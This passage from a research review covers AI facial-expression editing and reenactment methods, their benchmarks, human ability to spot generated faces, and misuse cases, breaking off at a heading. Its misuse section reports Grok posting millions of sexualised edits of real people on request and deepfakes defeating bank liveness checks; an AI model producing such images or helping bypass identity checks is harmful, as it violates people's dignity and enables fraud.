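| α | Calculation | e(α) | Requested face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) + 0 · (2, 4) | (2, 1) | Neutral |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) + 0.5 · (2, 4) | (3, 3) | Half-strength happy |
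| 1 | (2, 1) + 1 · (2, 4) | (4, 5) | Fully happy |

The slider can also go past 1. At α = 1.5 the embedding is (5, 7), which no prompt produced, and the model draws a stronger smile than the word alone would give.

Mixing the prompts for two expressions may not produce a face halfway between them. Mannering and colleagues found that such mixing caused sudden, uneven changes in the picture. Hua and colleagues had more encouraging results in their own test, where the untrained editor already followed the slider better than several earlier control methods. The two groups worked mainly with different editors, which may explain the disagreement. *PixelSmile* doesn't rely on the editor's existing ability to produce a "half happy" face, because it trains the editor to do so.

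Training a model to control the strength of an expression requires pictures in which that strength is known. Hua and colleagues collected about 6,000 portraits and as many anime images, then used Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to generate about 60,000 versions of them showing 12 expressions at various strengths. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Pro, gave every picture a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 12 expressions. A frightened face might get 0.8 for fear and 0.5 for surprise, whereas an ordinary dataset would label it only "fear". People checked a sample of the scores.

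During training, the score becomes the slider setting. The loss is

‖v(xₜ, t, e(α)) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

The editor is closely related to diffusion models, but it predicts a direction of travel instead of the noise. At time t, the network takes xₜ, a point between the starting point x₀ and the target picture x₁, and predicts a direction v. The correct direction is the straight line x₁ − x₀. If Gemini 3 Pro scored the target 0.4 for happiness, training sets the happiness strength α to 0.4, and the network gets a large error if it predicts a direction towards a broad grin. Over many pictures, the network learns what 0.4 should look like. "Half happy" therefore means whatever Gemini 3 Pro rates at 0.5, which is a reasonable standard but relies on one model's ratings.

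### Telling fear from surprise

Fear and surprise both widen the eyes and often open the mouth. People, recognition software and image generators all confuse the two, and they also confuse anger with disgust. A model trained on ambiguous pictures tends to generate much the same face for both expressions in a pair.

Hua and colleagues train on such pairs together. For one person they take a frightened picture P_a and a surprised picture P_b, and the model generates its own frightened version G_a and surprised version G_b. G_a should resemble P_a and differ from P_b, while G_b should do the opposite. An image-recognition network, CLIP, measures how similar two pictures are, and the loss for G_a is

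−log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ]

where s₊ is the similarity to the right picture, s₋ the similarity to the wrong one, and τ = 0.07 sets how sharply the loss reacts to a difference. If G_a resembles both pictures equally, the loss is 0.69. With similarities of 0.80 and 0.73 it falls to 0.31, and with 0.80 and 0.59 to 0.05. The model gains most by adding what distinguishes fear from surprise, such as the drawn-together brows. The same formula applies to G_b with the roles swapped, and the training averages the two.

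The swap was important. When the team applied the loss to only one side, training was faster at first, but the model ended up confusing the expressions more. When the loss applies to both sides, the model can't do well on fear by pushing every wide-eyed face towards that expression.

A contrast like this can also damage the likeness, since anything that makes the two pictures differ lowers the loss. *PixelSmile* therefore adds an identity term like the one in *Gen-AFFECT*, but compares the generated face with the training picture of the same expression rather than with the reference photo. This seems the better choice, because even the right person's frightened face differs a little from their neutral photo, and this term doesn't penalize that difference. But Nano Banana Pro made the training pictures, so if it altered someone's nose, the term favors the altered nose.

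The team removed each term in turn to test its effect. Without the identity term, expressions came out stronger, but hairstyles and skin texture drifted at high slider settings. Removing the contrast term gave the best likeness but the worst editing, since the model mostly went back to reproducing the input photo. Pumarola and colleagues had to penalise the same failure in 2018.

Hua and colleagues also mixed all 15 pairs of the six basic emotions and judged nine of the combinations believable. Mixing fear with surprise produced only one of the two emotions, and anger with happiness gave unstable results, as might be expected, since the two pull the mouth in opposite directions.

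### Mixing pictures instead of prompts

Mannering and colleagues get a slider without any training. They place emotion words on the plane of valence and arousal and join them into triangles. Any point that a user picks falls inside a triangle, or close to one, and the three corners get weights that add up to 1 and balance at that point. Suppose the corners are neutral at (0, 0), happy at (0.8, 0.2) and excited at (0.6, 0.8). A request for valence 0.55 and arousal 0.3 then means half happy, a quarter excited and a quarter neutral:

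0.5 · (0.8, 0.2) + 0.25 · (0.6, 0.8) + 0.25 · (0, 0) = (0.55, 0.3)

At each drawing step, the editor makes a separate prediction for each of the three prompts, and the method adds them up in these proportions. Because it mixes the predictions and not the prompts, it avoids sudden jumps between prompts. It also weakens the instruction near the centre of the plane, where expressions are mild, and strengthens it towards the edge. For human faces, the method can also morph three finished edits together and have the editor redraw the result to remove ghosting.

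The method works with new editors as they come out, and on cartoon and animal faces. It takes more computing per picture because the editor runs for several prompts. It has no identity term like the one in *PixelSmile*, so the likeness depends on the editor and on a prompt with the instruction to keep "the same facial features".

### Reenactment from a driving video

Reenactment takes expressions from a video of a moving face, called the driving video, and applies them to the face in a source photo. In LivePortrait, a well-known open system, one network estimates a set of 3D points for the source person's face in a neutral position. It also estimates the head rotation, expression, scale and position in each frame of the driving video. The system then calculates where the source person's points should go and warps the photo's features to match, and a generator produces the final image.

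LivePortrait calculates each point's new place as

x = s · (x_c · R + δ) + t

where x_c is the point on the neutral face, R the head rotation, δ the shift caused by the expression, s the scale and t the position in the frame. Liang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *PerformRecast*, argue that the order is wrong, and change it to

x = s · ((x_c + δ) · R) + t

When a person smiles, a lip corner moves towards the eye. In the picture, that movement goes up if the head is upright and sideways if the person is lying on their side. The old formula adds δ after the rotation, so the same smile needs a different δ for each head position. The network therefore has to include information about the head's position in its description of the smile, and this information is carried over to the new face. The corrected formula applies the smile before turning the head, so δ can be the same in both cases. FLAME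 also works this way, and the team uses 49 points from FLAME's surface to show the network what each quantity should be.

With expression and head pose apart, a user can replace just the expression. *PerformRecast* keeps the source's own rotation, scale and position and takes only δ from the driver. A film editor could in principle change an actor's expression in a finished shot and leave the head movement alone. A second mode adds the driver's expression to the one already there:

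δ_new = δ_source + δ_driver − δ_driver's first frame

Subtracting the first frame removes whatever expression the driver had when the recording began. If the driver starts with a slight frown, only the change from that frown reaches the actor. Subtraction is also a simple protection against leakage, because the natural resting position of the driver's mouth is mostly the same in every frame and should largely cancel out.

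Moving the points also disturbs the area around the face, so the jaw no longer lines up with the neck. Liang and colleagues first train a model that generates the face correctly but makes errors at its edges. They then train a second model to match the first model's output inside the face and the original frame everywhere else.

*Loki* (Navard and Lim, 2026) separates the two people earlier. It fits FLAME to both faces and builds a 3D head from the reference person's shape numbers and the driver's expression and pose numbers. From this head it draws a map that gives a diffusion model, for each pixel, the point of the face shown there and how far the expression has moved it. The reference person's appearance comes separately, from the photo. Navard and Lim trained the system on less than two hours of video, always with one person at a time, but it can still combine two people because the map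 has the same form whichever person the numbers come from.

In their tests, replacing the map with a plain list of the same FLAME numbers raised the model's expression error by 41% on same-person clips, apparently because the model then had to learn where on the face each number applies. Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou get good results with a plain list, but their model was trained on several times as many pictures and built on Arc2Face. The map therefore seems worth using when training data is limited.

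Navard and Lim say their signal contains no identity information by construction. This holds in the equations, where changing the expression values never alters the face shape. It's less certain for values measured from video, because software has to estimate whether a low mouth corner comes from the person's face shape or their expression. Navard and Lim acknowledge that the quality of the FLAME fit limits their method. FLAME also doesn't model the inside of the mouth, so they add a fixed hollow there, and the diffusion model has to make up the teeth and tongue.

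Jiang and colleagues reject such intermediate descriptions on the grounds that they lose frowns, pouts and twitching cheeks. Their system looks at the driver's actual photo, which brings the full risk of leaking the driver's identity. To teach the model to ignore that identity, they create pairs of pictures that don't exist in reality, showing the same expression on two different people. An early version of their model, trained on one person at a time, copies expressions very well but also carries over the driver's looks. They give it a random portrait as the identity, which changes the face somewhat, and then use a face-swapping program to change it further. Other software removes pairs whose expressions no longer match. A new model trained on the remaining pairs sees an expression on one person and has to draw it on another, so copying the driver's face no longer helps.

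*MYSTIQUE* uses a related method. During training, it randomly changes the face shape in the expression input and replaces the person in both the expression and lighting inputs, but the picture the model must produce stays the same. The model therefore has to get the identity from the separate set of photos of the target person.

### What each signal can and cannot express

These systems differ most in what a user can ask for. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a closed-mouth half-smile that is higher on the left.

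| Signal | What it controls | What it leaves out | The half-smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion word, with or without a slider | The general expression and its strength | Which parts of the face move, and how | "A little happy", probably on both sides |
| Valence and arousal | Any mood on a smooth scale | Which parts move; mixed feelings | Same as an even smile |
| Action units, one value each | Separate facial movements | The side of the face, unless the system has separate values for left and right | Unit 12 at low strength, on both sides |
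| Face landmarks | Positions of brows, eyes and lips, on either side | Frown lines, cheek movement; includes the driver's proportions | Correct lip line, perhaps on the wrong face shape |
| Blendshape parameters | The shape of the whole face, including uneven ones | Skin detail; whatever the fitting software misreads | Yes, if the software reads it correctly |
| Photo or video of another face | Nearly everything visible | Nothing in principle, but the other person may leak in | Yes |

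Valence and arousal give one point for each face, so they can't represent a bittersweet expression, which is happy and sad at once. Mannering and colleagues suggest using several points for such cases, though they have only early results. Action units vary in number and detail between systems. *AUHead* (2026), a paper on talking heads, lists 44 units in the full coding system but uses a set of 24, with values from 0 to 1. Trained coders can mark a movement as left or right, but a system like *GANimation* takes only one number per unit, so it can't record the side.

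Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou chose training data that includes lopsided faces. However, the blendshape numbers come from software, and its errors carry over into the picture. *FIELDS* cites earlier findings that 3D reconstruction tends to exaggerate expressions when its training puts too much weight on matching the emotion. This could turn a faint half-smile into a smirk before the image model starts.

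A lasting facial asymmetry is harder to handle than a passing one. Someone with facial palsy has a droop at rest, and if the fitting software counts it as expression, changing the expression numbers removes it and could produce an even smile that the person can't make. Healthy faces pose a milder form of the problem because most people smile a little unevenly in their own way. In FLAME, the same expression numbers move every face by the same amounts. The more exactly a signal specifies the smile, the more the result shows the smile of the person who supplied the signal.

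## How convincing are the results, and where do they fail?

A model can keep a near-perfect likeness by returning the photo unchanged or almost unchanged, which researchers call lazy editing. A useful test therefore has to measure both likeness and how much the photo changed. Many common measures cover only one, so a model that does this can score highest.

### A score that penalises lazy editing

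*FED-Bench*, a benchmark published in March 2026, consists of 747 triplets, each with a source photo, an instruction and a target picture that shows a good result. The photos are frames from film clips, so their backgrounds vary. The instructions come in a simple form ("change the expression from neutral to happy") and a detailed form that describes how the eyes, mouth and facial muscles should move.

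Matching real photos of the same person with two different expressions are rare outside the lab, so the team used Google's Nano Banana to generate the targets. For each photo, it made one candidate for each of the six other expressions on a list of seven. Five AI models classified each candidate by vote as positive, neutral or negative. Software ranked those that passed by how well they preserved the person's identity and the background, and three people chose the target from the top two. The vote used three broad classes because the best single model correctly identified the exact expression only 65% of the time.

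The final score multiplies three parts. Fidelity averages identity similarity, the steadiness of the background and a rating of image quality. Alignment averages two more ratings, for how well the picture fits the instruction and how closely its expression matches the target. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro supplies all three ratings. The third part compares the amount of change with the amount in the target:

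REG = d(source, output) / d(source, target)

penalty = exp(−(REG − 1)² / (2 · 0.5²))

REG stands for relative expression gain, and d measures how different two faces look to an image-recognition network. An edit that changes the face exactly as much as the target does has a REG of 1 and a penalty factor of 1, which means no penalty.

An edit's score is multiplied by a factor of exp(−(1 − REG)²/0.5), which is highest when REG is 1. The editor FLUX-Kontext-Dev averaged a REG of 0.35 on the simple instructions, and an edit with that REG has a factor of about 0.43, so it loses more than half its score. The best-ranked editor, Qwen-Image-Edit-Plus, averaged 1.18 on the detailed instructions, for a factor of about 0.94. InstructPix2Pix, an older editor that overdoes its changes, averaged 2.42, for a factor of about 0.02. An untouched photo has a REG of 0 and a factor of 0.14.

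FLUX-Kontext-Dev also had the highest identity similarity of the 18 editors on the simple instructions, at 0.86, but it finished fourteenth with a total of 0.120. Qwen-Image-Edit-Plus came first with a total of 0.492 and a similarity of 0.63. The team then fine-tuned FLUX-Kontext-Dev on more than 20,000 generated pairs, which raised its REG from 0.35 to 0.96 and its total to 0.325. Its identity similarity fell to 0.68, because much of the earlier likeness had come from leaving the face unchanged.

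By contrast, another version, FLUX-Kontext-Fill, kept the background almost perfectly and produced clean images, but its identity similarity was 0.11, so the pictures showed somebody else.

The editors scored lowest on matching the target's expression. Qwen-Image-Edit-Plus got 5.8 out of 10 on the simple instructions, and no other editor got more than 5.2. But the target is a picture Nano Banana generated of the actor looking happy or afraid, so an editor that drew the actor's real smile would lose points wherever it differed from the generated one. The ranking also leaves out Google's and OpenAI's editors, which many people use.

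### How the leading editors compare

Hua and colleagues test those editors on FFE-Bench, the benchmark they built alongside *PixelSmile*. Gemini 3 Pro labels the dominant expression in each edited picture, and accuracy is the share of pictures where the label matches the requested expression. Identity similarity is the average score from three face-recognition networks. The confusion rate covers pairs of expressions such as fear and surprise, and a rate of 0.5 would mean that the editor draws the same expression for both.

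| Editor | Accuracy, 6 basic expressions | Accuracy, 12 expressions | Confusion rate | Identity similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelSmile | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.65 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| LongCat | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Seedream 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
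| FLUX.2 Klein | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

*PixelSmile* leads on the six basic expressions but not on all twelve. Hua and colleagues attribute this partly to Gemini 3 Pro, which they consider less consistent on expressions such as "confident" or "shy". Every accuracy they report for the six basic expressions is a multiple of 1/51, so the test probably had 51 pictures, which would mean *PixelSmile* beat Nano Banana Pro by only one picture. Its gain over Qwen-Image-Edit, the editor it builds on, is much more reliable, at about 21 pictures.

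The grading may also favour *PixelSmile*, because Gemini 3 Pro both scored the expressions in *PixelSmile*'s training pictures and graded the test. *PixelSmile* had therefore learned what Gemini scores as happy or afraid, while Nano Banana Pro and GPT-Image-1.5 had no such training. On this evidence, *PixelSmile* and the two commercial editors are about equally good at producing a requested basic expression. *PixelSmile* is better at distinguishing similar expressions, and GPT-Image-1.5 is worse at preserving the person's identity.

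Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou tested their blendshape generator differently. They used photos of 1,000 people and gave each person five expressions from other people's photos. A classifier with eight emotion categories detected the intended emotion in 46.6% of the generator's pictures, compared with 35.9% for FineFace, which works from action units, and 23.5% for CapHuman, which works from a rendered 3D head.

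The 46.6% score is well above the roughly 12.5% expected from guessing, but it still sounds poor. The classifier probably caused some of the failures. *FED-Bench* tested three specialised expression recognisers on photos taken outside the lab, and all got less than 40% right. The comparison between generators is therefore more informative than the percentages.

Paraperas Papantoniou and Zafeiriou also asked 37 people which of the three systems best reproduced the wanted expression in 25 examples, and theirs received 72% of the votes. The question covered only the expression, so the result doesn't show that participants found the likeness better. The system's advantage shrank when it edited an existing photo. Its emotion accuracy was then 44.2%, against 43.9% for Face-Adapter, which uses landmarks. A finer measure compares the 3D expression parameters of the result with those of the target,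 and on this the system's error was about 14% lower than Face-Adapter's. But the software that measured those parameters had also supplied the system's instructions, which gives it an advantage.

Mannering and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, on faces from AffectNet, asking it for valence and arousal values spread evenly over the whole plane. It preserved identity much better than their own method, with a similarity score of 0.84 against 0.55. But it matched the requested values less closely, with a typical error of 0.53 against 0.43 on scales from −1 to 1, and its expressions varied much less. Mannering and colleagues suggest that text is a poor way to give a model numbers. The test may therefore understate how well GPT-Image-2 handles ordinary requests without numbers, such as "make her laugh".

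The same team found that the results depend heavily on the choice of word. With the open editor FLUX.2-dev, the typical error was 0.05 for "happy", 0.15 for "sad" and 0.31 for "angry", but 0.83 for "droopy". A cheerful portrait is therefore among the easiest requests. Uncommon or ambiguous words often produce a different mood from the one the user intended.

None of these face benchmarks covers the newer editors that OpenAI and Google have since released. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) tests all kinds of edits that require reasoning about time, cause or space. On its 100-point scale for keeping the rest of the picture consistent, GPT-Image-1 scored 73.6, Nano Banana 2 scored 91.1 and the Sunburst version of GPT-Image-2.5 scored 96.3. The newer editors therefore probably preserve faces better too, but the benchmark doesn't measure smiles or likeness separately.

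### Where identity similarity misleads

All of these comparisons rely on identity similarity, and *FED-Bench* tested how well it agrees with human judgement. Three annotators compared 2,760 pairs of edits, each pair made by two models from the same photo and instruction, and chose the edit that better preserved the person. ArcFace similarity favoured the majority's choice in 66% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. It was still the best identity measure tested.

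The full *FED-Bench* score agreed with people's overall preference 77% of the time, against 69% for the best existing measure. A common measure of how well a picture fits its text prompt agreed only 45% of the time, which is worse than chance. These figures support combining several measures, though the full score still differed from people's preference nearly a quarter of the time.

Identity similarity also falls when nothing is wrong, as it did in the real footage of actors whose expressions grew stronger. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of image quality, has the same defect. It compares the statistics of two sets of pictures, and a lower value is supposed to mean greater realism. Mannering and colleagues calculated it for sets of real photos, using neutral faces as the reference. Other neutral faces scored 8.36, while photos with a full range of expressions scored 13.40,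 which wrongly implies that the expressive photos were less realistic.

Hua and colleagues try to allow for this by treating a similarity of 0.6 to 0.7 as natural for an edited expression, values above 0.8 as a sign of copying, and values below 0.5 as severe distortion. By that rule, GPT-Image-2's similarity of 0.84 suggests copying. Its narrow range of expressions also suggests this. The rule is useful as a warning but too crude for judging a single picture, because a faint smile should hardly lower the similarity and the value also depends on which recognition network is used.

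User studies have the same problem. Mannering and colleagues had 66 participants compare their method with EmoStyle, an older editor that also works from valence and arousal, on 50 edits. Their method won 40 to 9 on matching the requested emotion, with one tie. EmoStyle won 41 to 8 on likeness and 33 to 15 on realism. But EmoStyle had changed the expressions only about half as much as the task required, and viewers who judge likeness alone will tend to prefer the face that changed less. When the team compared only small edits of equal size, 465 from each method, identity similarity was 0.69 for their method and 0.67 for EmoStyle.

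Hua and colleagues saw something similar with ten trained annotators. The slider in K-Slider hardly changed the face. Annotators gave the method the highest marks for identity (4.06, against 3.80 for *PixelSmile*) but by far the lowest for how smoothly the expression changed (1.36, against 4.48).

### Is it the person's own smile?

None of the studies described here directly tests whether a generated smile matches the person's real one. Such a test would give a model some neutral photos of a person, have it generate a smile, and compare the result with photos of the same person smiling. The targets in *FED-Bench* and the training pictures for *PixelSmile* are generated, and the expressions in the blendshape tests come from other people.

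Researchers often test reenactment by having a system reproduce a video of the person in the source photos, then comparing its output with the real frames. But if the person smiles in the video, the system receives the movements of that smile as input, so the test measures whether it can redraw a smile it has been shown. Dhingra and colleagues also had real pairs of photos, but their model too received a real picture of the wanted expression.

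Mannering and colleagues' footage of actors comes from MEAD, a collection that also includes neutral recordings. Hua and colleagues tried MEAD as alternative training data for *PixelSmile*. It could also be used for a direct test, in which a researcher gives a model only the neutral frames and keeps the rest for comparison. The test would need several real smiles per person, since nobody smiles exactly the same way twice. Posed emotions in a studio also differ from a laugh among friends. Ideally, the judges would be people who know the actors.

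Until someone runs such a test, little evidence supports the claim that these tools can show how a particular person smiles. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the best of them can produce a recognisable expression on a face that recognition software still matches to the person.

### Can viewers tell?

Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, tested whether knowing a face helps people spot a generated picture of it. They collected photos of 100 celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and had ChatGPT make a new picture of each, changing only the pose. They cropped the pictures closely and matched their general colour, brightness and blur to the originals. 115 people each judged 100 pictures, half of them real, and rated how well they had known each face beforehand.

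The participants were right 52% of the time, no better than guessing. The team's statistical model estimated a 32% chance of recognising a generated picture and a 70% chance of accepting a real photo. People tended to answer "real photo".

Viewers were more inclined to judge a picture real when the face was familiar. The model predicted that they would correctly accept 59% of real photos of the least familiar faces and 79% of those of the most familiar. For generated pictures, the predicted success rate fell slightly, from 34% to 29%. Apparently, a picture that resembles a well-known face feels genuine even when it is generated.

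Accuracy rose slightly, to 58%, in another experiment where 127 people saw each picture between two photos labelled as real. A fourth experiment left out the labels and asked 120 people which of three pictures was generated, if any. They were right 41% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Everyone in these experiments knew that some pictures were generated, whereas people looking at a friend's photos online usually have no reason to check.

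The experiments don't quite cover expression synthesis, because the prompt asked for a new pose and kept the other details of the photo. The model has to invent more to produce a new smile, so viewers may notice more flaws. Friends and relatives could be harder to fool than film fans, since they have seen the person laugh many times at close range. However, image models have improved since the study. Kramer and colleagues also note that ChatGPT clearly recognised some of the celebrities, because it occasionally refused to draw a specific person. Its training data may have helped it with those faces, but would not help with a private individual.

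Strangers' faces are no easier to judge. When Kramer and colleagues had ChatGPT generate faces of people who don't exist, 110 viewers got only 43% of their answers right, and their estimated chance of spotting a generated face was 20%. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 users to sort difficult real and generated pictures. Their average accuracy was 54% and improved little over repeated attempts.

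*What you see is not what you get anymore* cites a higher figure from an experiment in which more than 50,000 participants correctly identified 76% of the synthetic photographs. The collection included full-figure shots and group scenes as well as portraits, so it may have contained more visible mistakes. The same review cites a study of faces alone in which accuracy was 48% without preparation and 59% after participants had seen examples of typical flaws. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Faces Fool Most People, But Photo Training Improves Detection* (2025) reports that five minutes of training improved detection in a study of 664 people. Such training will probably become less useful as newer models stop producing the flaws it teaches people to look for.

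Viewers also overestimate their ability to spot AI faces, according to ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds*, which describes a test of 125 people, including 36 with exceptional ability to recognise faces. In *Is this real?*, people had trouble with deepfake still images but outperformed a detection algorithm on videos. A reenacted clip might therefore be easier to recognise as fake than a single frame from it, perhaps because movement gives viewers more cues.

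### Uneven quality across groups

Realism may also depend on whose face the model generates. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites earlier work in which viewers judged some generated faces, especially White ones, to be human more often than they did photos of real people. If models generate other people's faces less convincingly, those people get worse portraits, though fakes of them may be easier to spot.

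In the largest direct comparison, *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing*, Nair, Pandit and Kerner (2026) evaluated about a million pictures from six editors. They applied four edits in a row to photos of celebrities, changing the hair, the accessories or the direction of the head. They left out expressions because they found them too subtle to evaluate reliably, so their results are only indirect evidence about smiles.

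Their identity measure compares the edited face with other real photos of the same celebrity and takes the closest match, so copying a single picture raises the score less than it does on the usual measure. For most editors, this likeness fell by 22 to 33% on average over the four edits, and it usually fell most when the edit turned the head. The editors also made about 25 unrequested changes per 100 instructions. When asked for a bob cut, for example, they often straightened the hair or turned it brown.

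All the editors made more unrequested changes to men's faces than to women's, and dark-skinned men's faces had the most. Older faces generally had more than young ones. Part of the gap between men and women may arise because two of the eight features that Nair and colleagues tracked were beards and moustaches. Those features can't easily explain why dark-skinned men's faces had more changes than light-skinned men's. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash tracked the features and matched human labels only about 80% of the time, so its mistakes could differ between groups.

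The results for likeness are more mixed. In one of the two photo collections, Qwen-Edit lost 51% of the likeness when turning women's heads and 44% when turning men's. Nano Banana's results differed by at most three percentage points by gender or skin tone. Flux-Dev lost more of the likeness for darker skin, but it lost over 80% for everyone and is hardly usable for this purpose. In one collection, most editors preserved older faces less well than young ones, but the older group contained only 41 photos of eight people, and the other collection showed no clear trend.

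None of the studies described here, including the one by Nair and colleagues, compared faces with and without a facial difference such as a scar, a cleft lip or facial palsy. *CFCPalsy*, by Gao and colleagues, made synthetic pictures of palsied expressions but didn't test whether an ordinary editor keeps a patient's own face. An editor could plausibly make a palsied face more symmetrical, because most of the faces in its training data are fairly symmetrical. If it evened out a drooping mouth, the result could still get a high identity similarity, since recognition networks learn to match a person whatever the expression.

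## How are these tools misused?

People who misuse expression synthesis usually need only a picture that strangers will accept while scrolling, and rarely one that would fool the person's family. Participants in experiments by Kramer and colleagues accepted most generated faces even though they knew some were fake. Known misuse ranges from a single edited news photo to a chatbot that may have produced three million sexualised images in eleven days.

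### Tears added to an arrest photo

In January 2026, US federal agents arrested the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong over a protest inside a church in St. Paul, Minnesota, where a local immigration enforcement official was a pastor. Kristi Noem, the Homeland Security Secretary, posted a photo of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looks calm. Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026) reports that the White House then posted a version in which she is sobbing, without disclosing the change. The Electronic Frontier Foundation pointed out in Deeplinks' *Beware* (2026) that the edit also darkened her skin.

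Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day, and an Associated Press fact check confirmed that she had not been crying. The Intercept (2026) reported that a Google system for detecting the company's AI watermarks initially flagged the White House picture. This suggests but doesn't prove that someone made the edit with a Google tool.

This is expression editing in the strict sense, and it needs only one photo. It is effective because nearly everything else in the picture is true. The woman, the badge and the hands behind her back were all real, and a reader who checked would have found that the arrest took place. The edit changed only how she seemed to react. Staying calm under arrest is part of a protester's message, and the altered picture made her look defeated instead.

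The White House defended the picture as a joke. "The memes will continue," wrote its deputy communications director. Common Dreams lists two earlier examples from the same account: a woman crying in handcuffs in the style of a Studio Ghibli cartoon (March 2025) and a congressman's official portrait with tears added (July 2025). The cartoon is clearly not a photograph, but the Levy Armstrong edit was subtle enough that a viewer who hadn't seen the original could easily miss it, which makes it hard to call the picture a meme.

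The correction came quickly because another part of the same government had already published the original. Most people would not have a published original to point to. If the only photo of a tense meeting is on the phone of the person who edits it, the people in it cannot compare the edited version with the original.

### Borrowed faces in advertisements

In September 2026, followers of the lifestyle blogger Emily Schuman asked her about a weight-loss drug she seemed to be advertising. Someone had turned an old selfie from her car into a sponsored post in which she held up a vial of the drug for a telehealth company she had never heard of. SmarterArticles' *Deepfakes Did Not Steal Your Face* (2026) retells the case from a Guardian report by Arielle Pardes. The Guardian report describes at least two more fakes, including one in which a darker-haired Schuman applied a cosmetics brand's foundation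 and another in which she promoted blood tests on TikTok.

Schuman and her manager reported the drug advertisement to Meta, which owns Instagram, and had to chase the company for weeks to get it removed. The cosmetics advertisement was still circulating when the Guardian published its report.

Schuman has more than 500,000 Instagram followers but is unknown to nearly everyone else. Her followers noticed the fake because the product didn't suit her, but a stranger who saw the advertisement wouldn't have known that. The fake could harm her livelihood as well as her privacy, since a blogger who earns money from recommendations needs people to believe them.

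Fake experts may do more harm, because people act on medical advice. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found deepfakes of academics selling supplements (*How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements*). In one video, a fake professor recommends a probiotic for women in menopause. "It sounds good to try these but expensive," one viewer commented. TikTok blamed a moderation error for the delay in taking the posts down.

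Sometimes the person depicted had agreed to work with the company accused of misuse. Law360's *Influencer Says Underwear Co. Posted Lewd Deepfake* covers a lawsuit by a content creator who had agreed to be an underwear company's brand ambassador. She alleges that the company then made an AI version of her and posted a video showing it partly nude.

Investment fraudsters use the faces of well-known people. The communications company Fenimore Harper counted 143 Facebook advertisements with deepfakes of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, in the month to 8 January 2024, and estimated that they may have reached 400,000 people. One showed a fake BBC newsreader reporting that Sunak had made large sums from a scheme meant for ordinary citizens. Politicians are useful to fraudsters because they are familiar authority figures and there are hours of footage of them to copy.

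This evidence doesn't show how much money people lose to scams that use fake faces. Advertising reach includes everyone who scrolled past. The consumer group Which? cites an estimate by Juniper Research that social media companies earned nearly £3.8 billion from scam advertisements in 2025, but that covers all scams, not only those with generated faces. Revolut, a digital bank with an interest in making platforms pay more of the cost of fraud, commissioned the estimate.

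Lists of incidents can also undercount harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents through press reports. Its entry *AI Deepfakes Used in Celebrity Perfume Scam Mislead Consumers* (2025) classes a fake perfume endorsement attributed to the influencer Molly-Mae Hague as a "hazard" and not an "incident", because the article reported her warning but no confirmed harm. The rule is defensible, but it leaves out buyers who never learn that the endorsement was fake.

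### Identity checks that ask for a smile

Banks and other services often check a new customer's identity remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and then their own face, and software compares the two, usually with identity embeddings. A fraudster could hold up a printed photo of the document's real owner, so many services also ask the customer to blink, smile or turn their head. These services assume that only a live person with the matching face can do this.

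Reenactment undermines that assumption, because it makes a still photo of one person follow another person's movements. The real owner of the document may learn about the fraud only when a lender asks them to repay a loan they never took out. The bank loses money too, and honest customers face slower checks.

Hong Kong police said in February 2024 that, in one case, criminals had used eight stolen identity cards to make 90 loan applications and open 54 bank accounts, and had used deepfakes to get past face recognition at least 20 times. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned banks that reports of suspected deepfake fraud had been rising since 2023, often involving altered or generated identity documents. Banks file these reports on suspicion, and FinCEN did not say how many attacks succeeded.

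Companies that sell identity checks report much faster growth in attacks. They count the attacks they detect among their own customers, so a better detector produces a higher count. They also have an interest in alarming buyers. An attack that escapes detection isn't counted until someone complains.

### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which at the time also owned the social network X. xAI built Grok into X in December 2024, and in 2025 X began letting users tag the chatbot in a public thread and get a public reply. In May 2025, journalists found that Grok was answering requests such as "remove her clothes" by posting edited pictures, according to Digital Camera World. After that report, Grok began to refuse similar requests.

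In August 2025, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website. In December it released new image-editing features on X, and requests to undress people increased through the month. On 31 December, Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after.

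To get the pictures, users only had to reply to somebody's photo and type what they wanted. Paul Bouchaud, working for the organisation AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 95% were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. The altered picture therefore appeared under the victim's own post, where her friends and followers would see it.

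In the first days of January, Grok's account posted that there had been "lapses in safeguards". A chatbot probably wrote this, so it is weak evidence of what the company knew. X limited Grok's image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (reports differ) and about a week later said it would stop Grok's X account from putting real people in revealing clothing. By then, authorities in several countries had opened investigations, and Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

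Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The change did not cover Grok's own app and website, which continued to make sexual images in private.

### How many images were there?

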